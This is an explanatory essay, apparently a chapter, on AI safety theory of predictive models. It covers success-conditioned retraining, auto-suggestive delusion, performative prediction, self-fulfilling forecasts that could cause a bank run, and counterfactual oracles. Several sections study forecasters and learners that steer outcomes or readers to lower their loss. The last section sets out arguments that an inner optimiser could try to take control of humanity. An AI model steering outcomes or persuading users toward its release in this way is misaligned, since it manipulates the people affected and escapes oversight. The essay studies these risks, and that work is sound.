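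porby agrees. The *FAQ* states that a strong predictor restricted to catastrophic sequences will produce a catastrophe, whether the restriction comes from its training or from its prompt. Goal agnosticism offers only the chance to avoid such prompts, and it does nothing by itself against people who use them deliberately. porby put the overall chance of doom at about 30 per cent and attributed roughly three-quarters or more of that to misuse.

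The objection refutes any claim that a predictor is safe because it has no goals, but it does not show that the predictor had one. Given a different prompt, the same model would have continued with a conversation about lunch. porby argues that it would not have steered that conversation back to the catastrophe, as a system pursuing the outcome itself would have tried to do.

The depicted conspirators might be as hapless as many fictional villains, but a prompt can specify competent ones just as easily. Once a program carries out their plans in the real world, the model no longer determines whether the guard wakes up.

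## The three-card game: what happens when a predictor is asked for a winner

A user who wants a chess model to play well can ask it for the moves of a player who goes on to win, instead of giving it a player's rating. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a small card game to explain why this can produce a weak player even if the model predicts perfectly.

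### The winner's first card

In each of three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds score 1. Any sequence that starts with a heart scores 1 with probability 1/2, and all other sequences score 0. The best play is therefore three diamonds, which always wins.

Suppose the predictor has learned from players who choose every card at random. After opening with a diamond, such a player wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which happens a quarter of the time. After a heart, the player wins half the time. The overall chance of winning is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/8, and Bayes' rule gives

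P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (3/8) = 1/3

A perfect predictor that is told the player wins will therefore open with a diamond only one time in three. If it does open with a diamond, it always adds two more, because nobody in the data won with any other continuation. The simulated player's expected reward is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

This is much better than the random players' 3/8 but well below the 1 that the best play achieves. Taking the most likely card each time, which strengthened some of the chess models, lowers the result here, because the player would always open with a heart and get 1/2.

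### Playing as if somebody else will finish the game

A heart is the better opening for a random player. If the simulated player chose only the first card and a random player chose the other two, they would earn an average of 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/12, slightly more than the 3/8 from choosing every card at random. But the simulated player also chooses the later cards, and after a diamond it always chooses them correctly, so its preference for hearts is a mistake. It would earn an average of 3/4 if it tossed a coin for the opening and left the rest of its play unchanged.

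Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The simulated player chooses its current move as if the weak players in the data were going to make its later moves. To measure the incoherence, they compare the move probabilities in each position with and without the information that the player wins, and add up the divergences. The total is zero only if that information doesn't change the probabilities, which means the player already plays as it does in the games it wins.

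The problem gets worse when a plan needs more good moves in a row. In a ten-card version of the game, where only ten diamonds in a row are certain to win, the chance that a winning game opens with a diamond is 4/(4 + 2¹⁰), or about 0.4 per cent. The simulated player then earns barely more than 1/2.

Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model helps, because one third is the correct figure for these players and any other forecast would have a higher expected log loss.

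Adding a few experts to the data hardly helps either if the user still asks for a winner. If 1 per cent of the players always chose diamonds and the rest played at random, 35 per cent of winning games would open with a diamond. Most winners would still be ordinary players who had been lucky with a heart. If the data recorded who the experts were, a user could ask for an expert and get three diamonds every time.

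### Retraining on the wins

Suppose the simulated player plays 300 games. On average, it opens with a diamond in 100 of them and wins them all, and opens with a heart in 200 and wins 100 of those. If we train a new predictor on only the wins, it will open with a diamond half the time. We can then repeat the procedure with the new predictor.

| Who chooses the cards | Chance of a diamond opening | Expected reward |
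|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Predictor of random players, asked for a winner | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining on its own wins | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

At first, asking the predictor for a winner makes the best opening, a diamond, less likely. Each retraining then doubles the odds of a diamond, because the simulated player always wins after a diamond but only half the time after a heart. After nine retrainings, the odds of a diamond are 256 to 1 and the expected reward is 0.998.

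The predictor learns by minimising log loss throughout, so the preference for winning comes from the person who throws away the lost games. With each round, the data look more like the games of a single player that always takes its best option, so an accurate predictor comes to make a maximiser's choices. Leela's chess games resembled those of such a player from the start.

If someone changed the rules so that three diamonds lost, a network trained only on the old game would keep playing diamonds until new results changed its training data. Its success at the old game therefore doesn't imply that it has the goal of winning. The whole cycle of playing, filtering and retraining would adapt to the new rules, so it comes closer to pursuing an outcome than the network does.

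### When retraining reaches the best play, and how fast

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal strategy and that the incoherence shrinks to zero. The proof assumes a game with a fixed number of steps and finitely many states and actions. The reward must be 0 or 1, with a probability that depends only on the final state and action. The player must initially give every action a nonzero probability in every state.

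The theorem also assumes that each forecast is exact, but real data may not include the rare good move. If a developer collected 100 wins by random players in the ten-card game, there would be about a two-thirds chance that none of them opened with a diamond. In that case, a predictor trained on those games would not learn to predict a diamond opening, and retraining it on its own wins would not correct this.

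Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies the single step of imitating successes. The rule for updating the probability of an action is

new probability = old probability × (success rate after the action / overall success rate)

For the heart opening, this gives 1/2 × (1/2) / (3/8) = 2/3, as before. Russo proves that the step never lowers the success rate if carried out exactly, but it changes little when the available actions have similar success rates. In one of his examples, a player chooses at random between two slot machines that pay out 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. Imitating the successes raises the overall rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, which is 1 per cent of the possible gain. The player would need about 230 rounds to reach the point of choosing the better machine 99 per cent of the time.

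Russo also connects the procedure to reinforcement learning. If we collect new games after every small adjustment to the network, imitating the successes changes the network in the same direction as REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for raising expected reward. Training by imitation and training by reward are therefore closely related, and developers of chat assistants use both.

Russo left open whether repeated rounds converge in general. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that they do for a broad class of problems, including some with no fixed end and with rewards along the way. If the starting player has some chance of reward from every state, the rounds converge to the best strategy that uses only actions that player sometimes took. Brun and Sun credit Štrupl and colleagues with a similar result from 2022 under somewhat different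 assumptions.

Brun and Sun say their guaranteed rates of convergence are slow compared with standard methods, but that this can be an advantage because it keeps each new player close to the previous one. The rates are worst-case bounds, so convergence may be faster on typical problems.

### Decision Transformers and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested the theory on a Decision Transformer, a network built like a language model. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced the design, which learns from records of play labelled at each step with the reward still to come. To make it play, one enters a high reward and samples the actions that follow.

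They trained a network of 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and had it play against an opponent that moved at random. Then, in each of two rounds, they asked it for wins, recorded 10,000 of its games and trained it further on them. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5, and the scores are averages over four repetitions.

| Version of the model | Score moving first | Score moving second |
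|---|---|---|
| Not asked for a win | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Asked for a win | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Asked for a win, retrained once | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Asked for a win, retrained twice | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Asking for a win and retraining both helped, as the theory predicts. But the gains nearly stopped after the second retraining, even though a competent player who moves first should beat a random opponent almost every time.

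The theory also implies that a retrained model should play as well without being asked for a win as its predecessor did when asked for one. This held after the first retraining (0.73 against 0.71) but not after the second (0.77 against 0.82). Measured incoherence did not fall steadily either. For the player moving first, it fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theorem guarantees a fall only in the limit, so the figures do not refute it, but they give little evidence that the model improved because it became less incoherent.

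### What a Decision Transformer can learn from random play

In "Simulators", janus cited the Decision Transformer as a "supreme counterexample" to the idea that imitators cannot do better than the players they learn from. According to the essay, it achieved the best results in reinforcement learning despite learning from random play. A commenter pointed out that *Decision Transformer* used random data only in a toy example. When the commenter's own group trained Decision Transformers on random movements in simulated robot tasks, the models reached about 4 per cent of the performance they reached with data that included expert play.

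In the toy example, the network learned from 1,000 random walks of ten steps on a map with 20 points. Each step reduced the reward by one until the walker reached the goal, so asking for the highest reward meant asking for the shortest path. The network generated short paths, some of which it could have copied from parts of the random walks.

Nothing on this map happens by chance, so a sequence of steps that reached the goal once will reach it again. An exact predictor that is asked for a possible result will therefore always achieve it. The same request fails in the card game because some players who opened with a heart were lucky, and copying their card does not reproduce their luck. The model probably failed at the robot tasks for a different reason. Random movements hardly ever add up to a good performance, so it had almost no successes to learn from.

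janus is still right that a predictor can outdo everyone in its data, as the simulated card player and some of the chess models did.

Asking for an even better result can make the problem with luck worse. Russo imagines 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. One reliably pays about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. The reliable machine pays more than 0.8 about 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for a typical volatile one, so a predictor of random players will favour the reliable machine if we ask for a payment above 0.8.

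The reliable machine pays more than 0.99 only 1.5 per cent of the time, while a typical volatile machine does so about 6 per cent of the time. A predictor asked for a payment above 0.99 will therefore tend to choose volatile machines, which lowers its average reward. Its prediction is still accurate, because most people who get such payments played a volatile machine and were lucky.

### Treating one's own guesses as evidence

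The players in these games could see all the relevant information. A related failure occurs when the people in the data knew something that the predictor has no access to. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how a model can then treat its own actions as evidence about the world, which is usually called auto-suggestive delusion.

Douglas and colleagues give the example of a stock trader who always knows whether a share is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before every rise and sells before every fall, so always profits. A model learns from a record of the trades and profits, but not from the trader's private information. If rises and falls are equally common, the model correctly gives buying and selling a 50 per cent probability each. It also correctly predicts a profit after either.

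Now a program samples "buy" from the model's forecast and places a real order. The model still predicts a certain profit, because whenever the trader bought, the share was about to rise. But this order came from a random number and says nothing about the share. The two probabilities are

P(profit | the trader buys) = 1

P(profit | do(buy)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

The "do" marks an intervention, an action that someone sets from outside without the information that normally leads to it. A more accurate predictor of the trader would make the same mistake, as with predictor-policy incoherence.

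Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines to show how the error builds up over time. One machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best machine chooses it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best, so it starts by giving each one a probability of 20 per cent.

Suppose the predictor samples machine 3. If it treats the choice as the expert's, the odds that machine 3 is the best rise sixfold, because the expert is six times as likely to choose the best machine as any particular other one. If the machine then fails to pay, the odds fall by a factor of three. The probability that machine 3 is the best has still risen from 20 to 33 per cent, although the only real evidence is a loss. If the predictor instead treats the choice as an intervention, it updates only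 on the loss, and the probability drops to about 8 per cent.

They ran each version three times for 20 rounds. The version that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. The version that treated them as interventions was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of each run.

Ortega and colleagues note that inferring the hidden fact from the action would be correct if the action determined the fact. This is the case in fiction, where a model that writes that a shrewd trader bought a share can then write that the price rose, and the result will be an accurate story about shrewd traders. Similarly, a model that samples a wrong answer and continues as a novice can accurately depict a novice. The inference becomes a delusion when something outside the text, such as a real market, determines what happens next.

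A language model can make the same mistake about a fact. In another example from Douglas and colleagues, a model lacks the information to identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model then predicts text that treats Maxwell as the author and repeats the guess with growing confidence. Douglas and colleagues did not test this on a full-scale language model. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the text already contains most of what the writer knew.

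### Learning from what actually happened

Ortega and colleagues propose fixing this during training. The model acts, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done in the same situation. The model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action. This method requires an expert to be present during training. Ortega and colleagues describe learning the same thing from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem.

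Douglas and colleagues instead trained a model on its own attempts, with no expert to correct it. Their test used a padlock with 15 switches, which opens when they all match a secret code. The last five digits of the code change from game to game. The experts in the data know the whole code, so they never need to try a different setting of the last five switches. A model trained on their games learns to predict that the lock will open once someone has flipped these switches, even if the model guessed how to flip them.

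They then trained the model on its own games, each labelled with whether the lock had opened. This corrected most of the model's overconfidence. Their measure of delusion, the divergence between the model's forecast of success and the true chance, fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A model trained on random attempts instead of expert games succeeded only 0.05 per cent of the time, so most of the skill came from imitating the experts.

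This method depends on the label. If developers add a model's own text to its training data without labeling what was true or what worked, the next model learns that people who name Maxwell then treat him as the author. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining on such text will only confirm the model's delusions.

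## The forecaster whose predictions change what happens

A model's output can affect its later training data even if nobody copies its text into that data. If people read a forecast and act on it, the next data set records what they did. The forecaster then has some influence over the events it is scored on, and it could lower its loss by making those events easier to predict.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explored this in a short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019). In the story, a company is building a machine that predicts whatever its users ask about and aims only to minimise prediction error. The worry is that several answers might each come true if the machine gave them, and that it would pick the one with the least error, regardless of the effect on the world. An engineer replies that the machine does not distinguish its answer from the event it expects, so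 it never compares the effects of different answers.

The story is perhaps the strongest simple argument that a predictor would steer the world, because it doesn't assume that anyone gave the machine a bad goal.

### Three accurate forecasts of a bank failure

Suppose a bank's depositors all follow the same forecaster. A low forecast keeps them calm, while a high one makes them withdraw their money. If the bank then fails with exactly the probability in the forecast, every forecast is self-fulfilling.

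| Forecast of failure | Chance of failure once published | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.056 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.056 |

All three are perfectly accurate. A forecaster who always gives 50 per cent will see about 500 of 1,000 such banks fail, and one who always gives 99 per cent will see about 990 fail. The losses differ only because it is harder to predict the fate of a bank with an even chance of failing than of one that is almost certain to fail or almost certain to survive.

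Accuracy therefore gives no reason to choose one of these forecasts over another. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can pass a very demanding calibration test on outcomes it influences and still have the highest possible expected loss. The forecast of 50 per cent is an example.

Selecting forecasters by realised score does favour some of these forecasts. If a company tries each forecaster on 100 banks and keeps the one with the lowest total loss, the expected totals are 5.6, 69.3 and 5.6 nats. The company will almost certainly discard the second forecaster, and it is as likely to keep the one whose banks nearly all fail as the one whose banks nearly all survive. Log loss doesn't measure whether the outcome is good, just as it didn't measure the quality of a chess move.

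### Separating accuracy from steering

Write p for the forecast and f(p) for the chance of failure after publication. The expected log loss is

L(p) = −f(p) ln p − (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p)

and its slope is

dL/dp = (p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) · ln((1 − p)/p)

The fraction measures the pressure towards accuracy and is zero when the forecast equals the true chance. The rest measures the pressure to influence the outcome. It is f′(p), the rate at which the chance of failure changes with the forecast, multiplied by the difference between the loss if the bank fails and the loss if it survives. For a forecast below 50 per cent, the loss is larger if the bank fails, so a forecaster can reduce its expected loss by making failure less likely.

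When a model learns from a fixed record, its output cannot change what happened, so f′(p) is zero. Only the pressure towards accuracy remains, which is why prediction training does not reward instrumental behaviour.

Even when a model's forecasts influence outcomes, training can also avoid pushing the model to steer them. Engineers might publish a forecast, record what happens, and then adjust the model to fit the record. This adjustment treats the outcome as given, even though the forecast helped cause it.

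If both pressures act, the forecast with the lowest expected loss may be false. Suppose that the chance of failure is 15 per cent plus half the forecast. The only self-fulfilling forecast is then 30 per cent, with an expected loss of 0.61 nats. A forecast of 10 per cent makes the true chance 20 per cent, twice what was forecast, but its expected loss is only 0.54 nats. The lower forecast makes the bank safer and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the expected loss by more than the inaccuracy adds.

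### How training can come to reward influence

A developer can introduce the pressure to steer without changing the loss function. Choosing between models by the accuracy of their published forecasts is enough, as with the 100 banks. Reinforcement learning on the total score over many forecasts would also create this pressure.

Scoring whole outputs by their results has a similar effect. If developers reward a long report for a prediction that came true within a year, they also reward every sentence that persuaded readers to make it come true. In the three-card game, retraining only on wins gave the model a preference for winning, which training on log loss alone had not done.

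Repeatedly training a model on data it has influenced gives its forecasts a lasting effect on the world, but does not reward it for steering outcomes if each round only trains the model to fit the outcomes as they are.

Even a model trained only on a fixed record may later have to forecast events that depend on its answer. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that represents the world well enough to account for the readers of its forecasts. The model adjusts its forecast to match what it expects to happen, but each adjustment changes what it expects. This process can settle only on a self-fulfilling forecast, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts.

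They relate this to a dispute in decision theory. A forecaster that reasons causally, and considers how its report directly affects its score but not how the report affects the outcome, would also settle on a self-fulfilling forecast. An evidential reasoner treats each possible report as evidence about the outcome, so it would choose the report with the best expected score, whether or not that report is accurate. Training on a fixed record doesn't distinguish the two, because both ways of reasoning lead to the same forecast whenever the forecast has no influence on the outcome.

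### Whether proper scoring rules still reward honesty

The usual proof that log loss rewards honest forecasts assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and that most later work on scoring rules also relies on it.

Oesterheld and colleagues drop the assumption. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, so honest forecasts are the self-fulfilling ones. They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, in some situations, gives a dishonest forecast a better expected score than the only honest one. If we draw the relation between forecasts and outcomes at random from a sufficiently smooth and varied family, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it gives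 some outcome a probability of exactly zero.

In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether there will be a run on a bank. The chance of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

which makes forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent honest. We can work out the expected log loss for these forecasts and for two dishonest ones.

| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run once published | Expected log loss |
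|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 0.302 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.252 |

Of these forecasts, 97 per cent scores best, and it is very nearly the best of all possible forecasts. An AI minimising expected log loss would therefore exaggerate the danger slightly and bring about a run that a forecast of 10 per cent would probably have prevented. If it could choose only among the honest forecasts, it would still avoid 60 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an honest forecast between other honest forecasts always scores worse than at least one of them.

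The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has. For log loss with two outcomes, the bound is about 22 percentage points times the largest value of f′(p). In the earlier example, the chance of failure rose by half a point for each point of the forecast, so the bound is about 11 points, and the actual error was about 10.

They also simulated 948 randomly generated cases with five outcomes each, using a different proper rule, the quadratic score. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These figures come from random toy worlds and don't measure how much influence real forecasters have.

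If there are only two possible outcomes and we know a limit on the forecaster's influence, we can design a proper scoring rule whose best forecast is as close to honest as we like. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this guarantee must make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and only cents near one-half, and a model trained with such a rule might predict badly wherever the stakes were low. If there are several honest forecasts, the forecaster still has a reason to prefer an extreme one.

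With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every relation between prediction and outcome within a given limit on influence. Language models assign probabilities to thousands of tokens, so the two-outcome solution does not apply to them.

### Retraining on data the model has influenced

Perdomo and colleagues named this subject *performative prediction* in 2020. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it brings about would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data it brings about itself. In the bank-run example, all three honest forecasts are stable, but the optimal forecast is the dishonest one near 97 per cent.

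Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the data respond weakly to changes in the model compared with that curvature.

In the bank-run example, we can repeatedly replace the forecast with the chance of a run that it produces. If the first forecast is 50 per cent, the next ones are 47.6, 44.6 and 41.0 per cent, and the series ends up at 10 per cent. If the first is 70 per cent, the series rises to 90 per cent. The series stays at 60 per cent only if it starts exactly there.

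Oesterheld and colleagues think that a model trained this way could be safer than one that optimises its score, because its forecasts end up honest and are not selected for being easy to get right. That seems correct, but a forecaster with no preference between outcomes will still cause a bank run if its forecast happens to start at 70 per cent.

When the data respond strongly to the model, retraining may not settle. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose people would watch a video for 4 minutes because of its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing. Starting from a prediction of zero, retraining gives predictions of 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 minutes, which approach 8. If each predicted minute instead adds 2 minutes,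 the predictions are 4, 12, 28 and 60 minutes, and keep growing.

Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can stop this growth. With a penalty of 4 times the square of the prediction, each new prediction is

new prediction = (4 + 2 × old prediction) / (1 + 4)

and the series approaches 1.33 minutes. A video whose quality is worth 8 minutes ends up at 2.67, so the platform still ranks the videos correctly. Hardt calls the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, here the video's quality, a stable signal. He proves that retraining with a suitable penalty recovers the pattern of this signal however strong the model's influence is, provided the response has this linear form.

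The predictions are much too low, since people watch the first video for 6.67 minutes. Oesterheld and colleagues reject penalties of this kind because the score would no longer reward honest forecasts, even when the forecaster has no influence. But in this example, no possible forecast is honest even without the penalty, because the only self-fulfilling prediction would be minus 4 minutes.

### Language models trained on their own text

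Hardt counts chatbots and AI assistants among the systems whose outputs change people's behaviour, and argues that real learning systems cannot avoid feedback between model and data. He applies the idea of a stable signal to language models retrained on a mix of real and generated text.

Suppose people use a phrase in 20 per cent of the places where it would fit, but a model uses it in 50 per cent. If half of the next training set comes from people and half from the model, a new model that fits the mixture exactly will use the phrase 35 per cent of the time. Further rounds give 27.5 and 23.75 per cent, approaching the human figure. But if all the text comes from the model, the figure stays at 50 per cent. Any other starting figure would also persist, so every forecast is self-fulfilling, as in the first bank example.

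Real training sets are finite, so chance affects what each one contains. If a model uses a phrase 1 per cent of the time and the next training set contains 100 opportunities for it, there is a 37 per cent chance that the phrase never appears. A model trained only on that text may permanently stop using the phrase. Hardt cites work in which models repeatedly trained on generated text lost variety in this way, and other work in which fresh or accumulated human text prevented the decline.

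Sampling at a low temperature makes text more uniform even without such accidents. If a model gives two possible words probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, sampling from it at a temperature of 0.5 will produce the first word 69 per cent of the time. A second model that learns from this text and is sampled in the same way will produce it 84 per cent of the time, and a third that learns from the second's output will produce it 96 per cent of the time.

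Text can therefore become more predictable from one generation of models to the next, even though no model benefits from making it so. To find out whether a learner exploits its influence, we need an experiment in which doing so immediately hurts its performance.

### Tests of whether learners exploit their influence

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two small tests of this kind. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if the learner's forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Raising the second forecast from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error at the next step.

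Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent, which is used to train language models, did not take the opportunity. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners then made the false forecast, even though each still adjusted its parameters only to reduce its current error. Larger populations and more frequent replacement led to more failures. The loss function was the same throughout, and only the method of choosing between learners changed.

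In the other test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns the learner half a point more now but lowers its reward at the next step by one point. The researchers set the learners to consider only their current reward, so they should have defected. Population-based training again led many of them to cooperate.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed this test without any selection between learners. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation tends to occur in the good situation created by its previous move. The learner credits the current move for that situation, much as the imitator of a stock trader treated its own random orders as informed ones. Steering can therefore arise without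 selection on consequences, although this mechanism needs data in which the learner's actions affect its rewards.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed its readers' interests and determined which readers stayed. Over 20 runs, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but changed the readership faster and readers' interests more. The extra change appeared only among learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that less accurate learners could not find a way to cause it.

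Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another, greatly reduced the problem in the two small tests but did not work well in the recommender. All the learners were tiny, and the researchers had made the opportunities in the two small tests easy to find. The experiments are good evidence that selection can reward steering, but weak evidence about whether a large language model would learn to steer its readers.

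*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for language models. A researcher tells the model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asks which experiment those people will run next and what the result will be. The researcher then asks the same question after telling the model that people will ignore its answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments in the first case, it may be choosing outcomes that are easier to predict. But imitating people could produce the same difference, because people may also keep a plan simple when they know others will carry it out.

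### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, a system that chooses each answer as if nobody would read it. In their design, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes it, a separate mechanism occasionally withholds an answer from the users, and the system's score depends only on these occasions. The best answer is then always the one that would be right if nobody saw it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts, because what happens after people read an answer no longer affects the score.

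This is useful for warnings. If a bank has a 40 per cent chance of failing when nobody issues a warning, the oracle will forecast 40 per cent, and regulators can use that forecast to save the bank. The published forecast may then turn out to be wrong, but it is published to help prevent the failure.

The oracle is less suited to other questions. A driver who asks how long a recommended route will take wants an answer that accounts for everyone else who reads the recommendation, but the oracle's answer leaves them out.

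The method also yields few scores. If the mechanism withholds one answer in a hundred, developers need 10,000 questions to obtain 100 scores, and users go without an answer each time. Unread forecasts may also be unrepresentative once people depend on forecasts. Depositors who expect one every morning might take its absence as a bad sign and start a run, and the oracle would then learn to predict how people behave on mornings without a forecast.

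Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can contain, to prevent the system from talking its users into releasing it. That may help against elaborate persuasion, but even an oracle that could answer only "safe" or "likely to fail" could still determine whether a bank failed, if depositors believed the answer.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this for yes-or-no forecasts. His model includes audits, which somebody would have to carry out in practice.

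Alternatively, as Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, users could choose a forecaster that reports only self-fulfilling forecasts, and consult it only where exactly one such forecast exists and its outcome is acceptable. This avoids withholding answers, but users would need to know roughly how people would react to every forecast it might make, which for a bank run may be as hard as predicting the run.

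## Predictions that are harder than writing the text, and whether they produce a hidden agent

Predicting a bank run takes more ability than joining one. Each depositor only has to decide what to do with their own money, while a forecaster has to work out what thousands of them will decide. Yudkowsky makes the same point about text in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), in response to the argument that a model trained on human writing cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it.

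### Predicting a text from its hash

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. A computer can do this almost instantly, but for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash. Suppose somebody types 20 random letters, computes their hash and posts both on a web page with the hash first. Writing this page takes no skill, but to predict the letters after seeing the hash, a model would have to break the hash function.

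The log loss for a random letter is ln 26, or about 3.26 nats. If the hash has 256 bits and looks random, its loss is 256 × ln 2, or about 177.4 nats.

| Order on the page | Predictor | Loss on the letters | Loss on the hash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters first | Can compute hashes | 65.2 | 0 | 65.2 |
| Hash first | Has unlimited computing power | 0 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Hash first | Cannot break the hash function | 65.2 | 177.4 | 242.6 |

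A predictor with unlimited computing power could work out which hashes 20 letters can produce, so its total loss would be the same whether the letters or the hash came first. For a predictor that can't break the hash function, putting the hash first nearly quadruples the loss.

Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary cases. Scientists learn a result by running the experiment, but a model has to predict it from the text before it. Someone asked to make up nonsense words can say anything, while a model has to predict which nonsense they will say.

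Depicting a person is often easier than predicting them exactly. To depict someone talking nonsense, a model only has to sample nonsense of the right kind. But if it samples a hash and then the letters that supposedly produced it, the two won't match, and any reader with a computer can check. The model can't convincingly depict a person who posts a hash followed by the matching letters, even though that person did nothing difficult. In janus's prediction orthogonality thesis, the model's power limits which characters it can simulate, and the hash example shows that simulating a character can take far more power than the character has.

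### No ceiling at human ability

Yudkowsky's post concludes that the task of language models is harder than being a human. Several commenters objected, and one pointed out that human brains also predict what they will see and hear, which is equally hard if the predictions have to be perfect. Yudkowsky replied that he was claiming only that prediction training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, and that he had not meant to compare perfect performance on the two tasks.

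The same commenter argued that we learn little about a system from what its loss function would reward. People would benefit from predicting lottery numbers but haven't learned to. The hash is similar because a network that is slightly closer to breaking the function predicts the letters no better. Training improves a network by small steps, so it has nothing to reinforce here. Training is more likely to produce abilities that lower the loss gradually, such as knowing more chemistry or inferring a writer's mood from fewer words.

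Yudkowsky's argument therefore refutes the idea that models can't exceed human ability, but we can't use it to predict how far above that level a particular model will get.

### A capable model and an incapable character

Yudkowsky applies the argument to mistakes. He imagines an actress who knows you well enough to predict which errors you will make. She can play you convincingly by making those errors on stage, but that doesn't make her as prone to error as you are.

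The chess model Allie did much the same when it imitated weak players. A character's performance therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, and that bound may be very loose.

However, the model is not always more capable than the character. One commenter distinguishes systematic errors from random ones, and argues that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to repeat the process that produces it. A network can predict a pupil who thinks that longer decimals are larger by applying the pupil's rule, without representing the correct one. It needs both rules only if it also has to predict pupils who use the correct one. A predictor can usually learn only how often random errors happen.

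A model that depicts a fool may therefore be far more capable than the fool, but its extra ability need not serve any goal of its own. Predicting a storm takes a supercomputer even though the storm has no intelligence, and the supercomputer's power is no reason to think it has goals.

The ability could still be dangerous. If a model could break hash functions, a user might get it to recover passwords by giving it a web page on which the password would be the next line. But the goal would be the user's, and to show that the model has one too, we need a further argument about how it makes its predictions.

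### From search to a goal

The usual argument has three steps. Some predictions are easier to make by searching through possibilities. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss, so it tends to build a search into the network. The search then acquires goals in the world beyond making the prediction, which makes it an inner optimiser.

The first two steps are plausible, but the third is doubtful. Adding a search improved Allie's predictions of the strongest players' moves, and a large network might learn to do some of that search internally, although it can do only a limited amount of computation for each token.

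Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. One, from a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, is that predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to think about, and that these decisions serve the goal of predicting accurately. On this argument, the part of the system that makes the decisions would try to take control of humanity and use everything available to improve its predictions, because most goals are easier to achieve with more resources.

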